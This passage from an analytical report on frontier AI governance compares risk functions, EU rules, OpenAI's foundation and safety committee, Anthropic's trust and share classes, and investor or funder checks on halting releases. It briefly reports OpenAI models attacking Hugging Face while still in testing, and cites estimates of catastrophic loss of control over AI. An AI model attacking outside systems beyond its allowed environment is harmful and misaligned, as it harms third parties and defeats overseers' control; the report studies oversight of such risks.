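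Critics have identified several ways a risk function can fail. Its staff may work so closely with profit-making teams that they come to share those teams' appetite for risk, or they may lack the skill to question them. They may also not realise that they see only what the product teams choose to show them. In an AI laboratory, the staff who understand a new model best are often those who built it, so it is especially hard to recruit people who can challenge them. Having three layers of checking can also encourage staff in each layer to rely on the others.

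### What European rules require

Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to much of this model. They can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and they agree to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The code separates responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and checking that the whole process works.

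A company can satisfy the commitment by giving oversight of risk to a board committee and ownership of it to the executives who run research or product development. An executive with no responsibility for those activities supports and monitors those executives, and internal or external auditors check the process. The code also commits companies to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. That addresses a weakness of many risk functions, which lack the means to carry out their mandate.

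Under OpenAI's governance framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework does not state whether they can block a release, and it names no executive as the owner of a risk. It is only a public summary, so the version regulators receive may be more specific.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In the hospital example, the data scientist has the competence and the clinical director has the authority. To comply, the hospital would have to train the director to understand drift, give the data scientist the power to suspend the model, or have the two work together closely enough to act as one. The article does not require the overseer to be independent of those whose budget benefits from the system.

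Hospitals and other users have more time to prepare than the Act originally allowed. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as triaging emergency patients. The duties for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law were postponed until August 2, 2028.

### Managers gain from the release

A risk function can give an executive better information, but it does not change what she gains or loses. In the earlier example, society would want the company to stop when the chance of harm exceeded 5%, while the company would stop only above 16.7%. Suppose the chief executive follows the company's interest and replaces her own guess with an accurate estimate from her risk officer.

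| Her guess | Accurate estimate | Her decision before | Her decision after | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Release | Stop | Stop |
| 20% | 3% | Stop | Release | Release |
| 3% | 10% | Release | Release | Stop |

The risk officer improves the decision in the first two cases, once by preventing a needless halt. In the last case, she does her job perfectly and the company still releases a model that society would be better off without. To change that outcome, someone with different incentives would need a veto, or the company would need to bear a larger share of the harm.

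Competition can lower the company's standards further. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. It may do so only if it announces the change publicly, the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk against one another, their standards could weaken together.

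Managers also control the people who are supposed to challenge them. They can replace a difficult adviser when her term ends, cut her budget or reorganise her team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying that the company had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders in these areas all reported to the head of safety. That reporting line would separate the research leaders from the product teams but would not protect them from the executives above the head of safety.

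How much managers gain by underfunding a risk function depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cutting the testing budget makes a release easier if the company treats a model as safe until tests show otherwise, but harder if it treats the model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes taken the more cautious approach, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it did so with Astra. However, it describes this as a precaution, and the framework does not require it for every model. A binding rule would give executives a commercial reason to fund good tests, but also a reason to prefer tests that are easy to pass.

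### A record of each decision

Supporters of management control can reply that executives would behave differently if they each had to record what they knew. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a written record of every consequential decision. If the hospital's clinical director decides to keep using the triage model, she might write the following entry, in which the figures are invented.

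| Part of the record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The model ranked 6 of 40 seriously ill patients too low this month, compared with 2 of 40 before the new form |
| Prior challenge | The data scientist recommended suspension. The director kept the model but ordered a nurse to check every low ranking |
| Named owner | The clinical director |
| Reversibility | Nurses can return to manual triage within an hour, but harm to a patient may be permanent |
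| Outcome | To be added in two weeks: patients missed, waiting times, and whether the nurses' checks worked |

The data scientist has to raise her challenge before the decision, while it can still change what the director decides. Recording the challenge also protects the data scientist, who can later show that she warned the director. The entry on reversibility shows how much evidence the director should want before going ahead, since she needs less certainty if she can undo a mistake within an hour than if it would be permanent. Recording the outcome lets the hospital check the director's judgement against what happened, including cases in which she suspended a system unnecessarily.

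A record can also change the company's incentives in the earlier calculation. If it helped injured people prove what the company knew, the company might bear 60% of the harm instead of 30%. Its threshold for stopping would then fall from 16.7% to 100/(0.6 × 2,000), or about 8.3%. That is still above society's threshold of 5%, but the company would now stop at a 10% risk.

The same prospect of a lawsuit gives executives a reason to put little in writing. They may ask for bad news by phone, or avoid asking at all. Requiring a written challenge from someone outside the product team makes it harder for executives to remain unaware of problems, but only if that person can see the test results and write without fear of losing their job. Staff may also complete the record as a formality after everyone has made up their minds.

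OpenAI already keeps parts of such a record. It documents the advisory group's reasoning and its own justification for accepting a risk, but neither of its frameworks requires the record to name the person who accepted the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that laboratories should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would then be written while stopping could still prevent a dangerous model from existing. The company describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, as an aspiration.

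A decision record makes an executive accountable only if someone with power over her reads it. If the chief executive's own staff hold the records and decide who sees them, she can overrule a warning and face no questions until something goes wrong.

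## The case for a body that investors do not control

A board of directors can read the chief executive's decision records, question her about a warning she overruled, and dismiss her. But in an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and profit from releases. A board that served its shareholders faithfully would approve the release in the earlier example, which had a 10% chance of harm. On average, that release was profitable for the company, but outsiders lost more than the company gained.

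OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded by creating a mission guardian, a body with power over the company to protect its purpose against investors' interests. OpenAI's guardian is a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic's is a trust.

### Why the guardian should have no stake

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock-market listing, adds that directors must weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty allows directors to give up profit for safety but does not specify how much. Directors who want another term have reason to choose the balance preferred by whoever elects them.

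Anthropic therefore lets a trust elect most of its directors, and it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". A trustee who gains nothing from a release can count outsiders' losses in full. In the example, she would decide differently from an equally well-informed executive only when the risk is between 5% and 16.7%.

A trustee with no stake in the company can still judge badly. Like an official whose only job is to prevent accidents, the trustee might refuse releases that would benefit society. A mission that covers benefits as well as dangers can correct for this. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which all three promise to benefit humanity. A trustee who takes such a mission seriously has to consider what people lose when a company holds back a good model.

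### What OpenAI's foundation controls

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general reviewed the plan for more than a year. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". After she and California's attorney general pressed OpenAI, it kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025.

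The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting to its restructuring. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025 that this right is "non-exclusive". Others may therefore be able to remove directors too, but they could not choose the replacements. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry votes for directors. Investors therefore cannot gain seats through a stock-market listing without the foundation's consent.

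On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. Directors could normally weigh the $100 million a release would bring in against its possible harm, but under this rule they may count the money only if it serves the mission.

That exception could be wide. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off with OpenAI at the frontier than with a less careful rival there, and that staying at the frontier takes revenue. The competitive pressure that the rule was meant to exclude would then re-enter the director's decisions as an argument about the mission. The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words.

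### The committee that can halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the most direct power in this structure. It can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. If the chief executive approves a release against the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, the committee can still stop it.

The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, under a contract between the foundation and the company. A veto over releases alone would not have stopped the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were still in testing. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, and its approval right may cover tests and training runs. The public cannot check whether it does, because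 OpenAI has not published the contract, though it agreed to give California's attorney general a copy.

There is some evidence that the committee has real authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback when it used its powers.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap does have advantages, since directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its plans early, and two separate boards could issue conflicting instructions. But Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's board, may observe every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. His position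 suggests that a foundation director can be well informed about the company without a vote on its board.

Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill, interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

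The overlap may also make the committee less secure. The shared directors hold nine of the 11 votes on the foundation's board, which the committee is part of. If the committee halted a lucrative release, those directors could replace its ordinary members or narrow its powers, unless the foundation's internal rules prevent it. The foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum requires no such notice for changes in membership.

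OpenAI had promised both states that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum". OpenAI had earlier written that a second foundation director would "transition" to serving only there, but appointing a new director allowed it to keep the promise without removing anyone from the company's board.

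Christiano does bring the committee expertise and a record of public disagreement with the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members and OpenAI's leadership took these issues, but that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The foundation argued that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

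### The foundation's own money

The foundation has a financial interest in the company it oversees. It held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The money is for charitable work, not for the directors, but a long pause that lowered the company's value would leave the foundation with less to give away. A director could argue that a larger endowment benefits humanity, and so consider the share price in decisions that are supposed to ignore it.

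Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Not For Private Gain observes that both companies are OpenAI customers featured on its website, which may create conflicts of interest. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's judgement.

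### A part-time committee without known staff

The safety committee consists of part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone specifically to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. The foundation also had no chief executive. It may have oversight staff it has not announced, and committee members can question the company's own researchers. But a committee that relies on those researchers for information can easily end up with formal authority and little real authority.

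Invented figures can illustrate what staff could be worth. Suppose the committee learns the true risk in one of every five releases like the one with a 10% chance of harm. Each release it stops spares society an average loss of $100 million, so its oversight is worth $20 million per risky release. If a small staff raised the detection rate to three in five, that value would rise by $40 million, to $60 million. A staff costing $10 million a year would pay for itself even if OpenAI proposed only one such release every four years.

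The foundation could probably get this help if it insisted. Under the memorandum, the company must give the foundation the employees, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. But nine members of that board also sit on the company's board, which would have to meet the demand.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, and even Not For Private Gain agrees that such research is not the foundation's job. But Taylor's description left out the foundation's duty to oversee the company.

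### Who checks the foundation

California and Delaware made the foundation accountable, in Bovens's sense, to their attorneys general. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its exclusive right to appoint directors. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the attorney general time to go to court before the change takes effect.

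The public has less information. The company promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026 and seems to have published none by early December, more than 13 months after the agreement.

The California Attorney General has already sued over another matter. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company as defendants over the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Whatever the court decides, the case gives the foundation's directors a reason to ask about dangerous tests before they begin.

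### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic completed its stock-market listing on November 20, 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), about $93.5 billion in total. They received far less control than buyers of that much stock usually get. The preliminary prospectus, filed on October 26 and subject to change before the sale, divided the company's shares into five classes.

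| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
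| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reported on the day trading began. Shareholders elect the other three in a vote where the founders' single share outweighs all other shares combined. Even if all the outside investors voted together, they could not elect one director against the founders' wishes.

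Anthropic thus has two protections against investor control, and they give power to different people. The trustees are supposed to be independent of the business. The founders include its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. Their 50.1% keeps power with management, so the usual objections to management control apply. The filing defends this arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. That may be true, but the argument depends on the founders' character rather than on any check on them.

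### Electing directors is not a veto

The trust has no general vote, and its main power is over who sits on the board. Suppose the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model on Friday. They could try to persuade the four directors they elected to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive or instruct him to wait. Dismissal is a drastic way to delay a product, and when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, it had to reinstate him within days. The threat of removal may still make directors listen, if the trustees hear about the release in time.

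OpenAI's safety committee could halt the same release directly, while Anthropic's trust is further from the decision. But the trust has less financial interest in the outcome, because its Class T share gives it no part of the profits, whereas OpenAI's foundation holds a stake worth many billions.

Even when the trust's directors intervene, they must balance the mission against investors' returns, as directors of any public benefit corporation must. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must set investors' returns aside on matters of safety. It is also unclear whether a release would come before Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of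 the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

A body entitled to elect most of a board can also lack a majority in practice. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported in early October that one of the four board seats elected by the trust was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but until it did, the chief executive could have won a vote that all of the trust's directors opposed.

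### Who the trustees are

The trust is meant to have five members, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. Later that year, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust.

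The trustees have long careers elsewhere, which should make it easier for them to displease Anthropic. They may find it harder to judge whether a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The prospectus lists AI safety among the areas of expertise trustees should have. Trustees whose main task is choosing directors may not need to interpret test results themselves, but they need to know which candidates can.

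The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character. One-year terms are also a risk, because a trustee who repeatedly disagrees with the others may not be re-elected.

The trust was meant to make the board more independent of investors, but it has also allowed management a larger part in running the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

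### How the trust could lose its power

A guardian protects the mission only if the people it might obstruct cannot easily remove it. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required the consent of the trust itself and a supermajority of several classes of shares to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock. The charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. But the agreement that governs the trust is not public, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. He expected Anthropic to amend the charter again for the listing.

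The October prospectus introduced the founders' special share and the employees' Class E shares. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, insiders can remove the trust even though outside investors cannot. That may be a sensible safeguard against incompetent trustees, and employees who joined for the mission might refuse to help the founders abandon it. But founders and employees who own shares also profit from releases. If the trust blocked a release that both groups wanted, its independence from outside investors would not stop them from overruling it.

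The balance will change as the founders leave. Once most of them have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

Anthropic has also planned for a future without the trust's special share. Reuters reports that directors would then still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. According to the filing, such arrangements are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and Anthropic declined to comment further. Flexibility is valuable in a structure nobody has tried at this scale. Without the share, though, directors whom the trust no longer elects would be responsible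 for the public purpose.

Anthropic still needs investors' money, whoever controls the votes. Mowshowitz estimates that the company had about $131 billion on hand in October and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Investors who cannot elect any directors can still decline to buy shares in the next funding round.

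## The case for giving funders the last word

An investor who distrusts a mission guardian can stay out of the next funding round, but that does not protect the money she has already invested. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that investors are safer if they can also remove the guardians. They warn that people who lose nothing when a company fails can damage both its investors and its mission.

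### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter warn that mission guardians may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, giving way because the company needs capital, its founders want to grow, and employees paid in shares want the price to rise. But guardians who do too much are hard to restrain. Investors can judge a manager by profits and replace her if she does badly. They cannot vote out a trustee, and nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to reward her for producing it. If she misreads the mission, or confuses it with a cause of her own, the people who bear the consequences cannot correct her.

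Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They expect investors to use it rarely, because guardians who know about it will avoid anything that most investors strongly oppose. They took the switch from Anthropic's trust as it stood in May 2026, before the listing. The listing may have moved the power to end the trust from outside investors to founders and employees.

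### The Ben & Jerry's case

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to preserve its social activism. Unilever controlled finance and operations and chose the chief executive, while an independent board took charge of the social mission and brand integrity. Nine of the board's 11 seats belonged to directors who chose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

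Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private for two decades. The board says its objections led Unilever to keep open a Vermont factory that the chief executive had proposed closing in 2008. But in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022.

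At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever faced lawsuits in Israel and the United States, and its market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion. But the company published disappointing results at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall the boycott caused. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger loss of $20–26 billion over the following months, a period long enough to include even more unrelated news.

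In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls for as long as he liked. The directors had wanted to end those sales but helped make them permanent. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

In a later settlement and its amendment, the directors did win promises from Unilever of $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or support the farmers. The two sides later fought over both promises. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, and the new owner imposed a term limit that forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. In early 2026,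 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

The law review article *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead treats the unchecked parent company as the threat to the mission. The facts fit both accounts, because the directors had enough power to start a boycott but not enough to carry it out. Either removing their power or adding to it might have prevented the outcome. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is relevant to weighing his account of who was at fault.

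### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They exclude Hershey, controlled by a trust that funds a school, and Novo Nordisk, controlled by a foundation that funds medical research, because both owners need the profits for that work. Two of the three companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, gave investors no formal way to remove the guardians, and both had a public crisis. OpenAI's was the failed dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023.

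Two failures out of two is weak evidence about how often such arrangements fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing, both would fail 25% of the time, and even at 30%, both would fail 9% of the time. Both arrangements also lasted a while before failing, about 21 years at Ben & Jerry's and four at OpenAI. There is no comparison group of similar companies with ordinary boards, some of which would also have had crises.

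The two cases also differ in kind. A boycott over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict arguably lay outside Ben & Jerry's original mission, which concerned things like sustainability and charity. A guardian whose powers cover only AI safety has less room to stray from its mission, though Fried and Reiter point out that safety questions arise in many AI projects. At OpenAI the guardians lost because employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for the chief executive's return. That suggests the guardians were too weak at least as much as it suggests they were too strong.

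Fried and Reiter's claims are modest. They do not say that guardians always fail, and they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians free from investor control. They concede that a kill switch makes it harder for guardians to protect the public. Their evidence supports a warning to investors more strongly than a rule about who should be able to halt a dangerous model.

### Investors bear only part of the harm

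In the earlier example, society should refuse a release when the risk of harm exceeds 5%, while the company gains from releasing at any risk up to 16.7%. Investors share the company's position, so the effect of giving them power over the guardians depends on the level of risk.

| Chance of harm | Guardians refuse the release | Investors overrule them? | Effect on society of giving investors this power |
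|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Mistakenly | Yes | Gains $40 million |
| 10% | Rightly | Yes | Loses $100 million |
| 20% | Rightly | No | None |

With these figures, the power benefits society only if guardians wrongly refuse 3% risks more than 2.5 times as often as they rightly refuse 10% risks. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back when humanity really is in danger, partly because they fear public criticism or government intervention. That is most plausible when the danger is obvious, but at a 10% risk, investors could sincerely call the guardians unreasonable.

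Some investors bear more of the harm than others. A pension fund that owns a small part of every large company also loses when an AI system damages the other companies. Suppose half of the $1.4 billion in harm to outsiders falls on companies in which the fund holds the same percentage stake. The fund bears its proportional share of 65% of the total harm, rather than 30%, and should want to stop at a risk of about 7.7%. It would still ignore injuries that don't affect any company's accounts.

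Most investors also lack the time and expertise to judge the risk, and the laboratory may have good reasons not to publish its test results. US securities rules generally stop a listed company from giving important information to selected investors but not to the rest of the market, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. A large shareholder therefore cannot expect to be told privately about a worrying model. If investors had the last word, they would often depend on management's account of the risk, so management would keep the real authority.

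### How funding raises the price of stopping

Funders also influence decisions about halting AI without voting on them, because their terms for supplying money and computing power affect how much a pause would cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it owes even if it does not use the capacity. Chip leases raised the total to as much as $750 billion. But many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice.

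By early November the total had reached $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These obligations include some power deals that run for 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, and by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

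A bill that the company must pay either way should not, by itself, affect whether it releases a model. It matters if losing the revenue from the release would leave the company unable to pay or deprive it of further funding. Suppose that holding back the release would make the company in the example miss a revenue target and lose financing worth $100 million to it. The release is then worth $200 million to the company before counting any harm, and its threshold for stopping doubles from 16.7% to 33.3%.

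Anthropic has at least one arrangement of this kind. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. How this affects Anthropic's decisions depends on how close it is to missing a target. A company far ahead of its targets could delay a model without losing any of the money.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

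Several of Anthropic's funders earn money from it in more than one way. When the company went public in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners bought $26.0 billion of its non-voting shares in a separate private sale, according to Anthropic's announcement. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, uses the final prospectus to show that five of these seven companies already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

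| Company | What it sells to Anthropic | Investment in shares | Further financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing | About $10 billion at the listing | $10 billion, subject to conditions |
| AMD | Chips | $2.5 billion at the listing | Up to $2.5 billion as chip deliveries and installation reach set milestones |
| Broadcom | Computing equipment | About $1 billion at the listing | $42 billion in notes to pay chip rent, at 9% interest |
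| Amazon | Cloud computing | None at the listing, but a 14.6% stake from earlier investments | Not disclosed in these accounts |

The interest on Broadcom's notes is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. At 9% a year, $1 billion borrowed this way would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years. That helps Anthropic when cash is short, including during a pause, but leaves it with more to repay afterwards.

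A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic has mixed interests in a halt. A short pause might cost the supplier little, because Anthropic owes it much of the money either way. A long one could threaten its future orders, the value of its shares and the repayment of any loan. Its shares carry no vote on general matters, so its influence comes from its contracts. Zinner cautions that a supplier's contractual rights don't show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic.

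### Asking whether a pause survives a missed target

Funders who help make it expensive to stop an AI system can also be asked to answer for what they finance. Rosenbacke and colleagues want both investment funds and laboratories to say publicly who can stop a system and who answers for letting it continue. A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a method of stopping the system that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A fund could demand this before investing, without having to understand the model.

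In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, suggests that investors look for a company that specifies who can impose a pause, on what evidence, and who can override it. The company should also decide in advance what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Before approving a launch, its board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on executives' pay.

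Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of that test. It must pay about $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, an average of $17.4 billion every 90 days, compared with third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. But delaying one model would not stop customers paying for the existing ones, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after fees, enough to cover the whole year's commitments with about $46 billion left over. Anthropic could therefore survive a 90-day delay, thanks largely to its new investors. A later delay would be harder to survive, because more than $800 billion of the commitments fall due after that year and paying them depends heavily on future revenue.

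Investors can partly tell from Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy who can say no at the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally decide. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The trust then has something close to a veto, in addition to its power to elect directors. Sharma would still ask how the company would settle a disagreement among these parties, and who makes sure it gets the approvals before going ahead.

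### Votes and lawsuits

Shareholders can put such questions to a vote, though in the United States most shareholder proposals are advisory. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of US labour unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. More than a third of the votes cast supported the proposal. A company can ignore such a result, but its directors may choose to publish a report rather than face the same request, with more support, the following year.

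At Anthropic, the vote total could understate a shareholder protest. If the founders cast their 50.1% of the votes against a proposal that holders of 60% of the ordinary shares supported, the recorded support would be only about 30%. Investors could ask the company to publish the outside shareholders' votes separately, which would make the result more informative.

Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, shareholders can also sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, or who knowingly ignored warning signs. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after its contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI laboratory could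 face such a suit if they never arranged to hear about dangerous capabilities.

The doctrine gives directors a reason to obtain warnings but much less reason to act on every one. A board that hears the evidence, discusses it and lawfully approves a risky release is unlikely to lose a case brought under the doctrine. Any damages normally go to the company, whose losses may be much smaller than the public's.

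Directors of a public benefit corporation also have a duty to consider the public, but the public cannot enforce it. Fried and Reiter explain that only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission, and that in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares. Outside investors would find it even harder to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust. According to Sharma, they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the case. Amazon and Google have large stakes but hold non-voting shares, which presumably would not count toward the 10%.

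### Money with safety conditions

Funders can avoid judging a model themselves by making their money depend on somebody else's judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues see contracts that give an outsider the power to stop a system as a step between voluntary disclosure and law. Anthropic's financing already depends on conditions such as revenue targets and delivery milestones. A lender could similarly release its next payment only after an outside supervisor confirmed that the laboratory met agreed safeguards.

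A contract could also make pausing cheaper for the company. If the funder in the example above agreed to suspend the revenue target during any halt that a supervisor ordered or endorsed, the company's threshold would fall from 33.3% back to 16.7%. The funder would bear some of the cost of the delay, and might reasonably ask to limit how long the suspension lasts.

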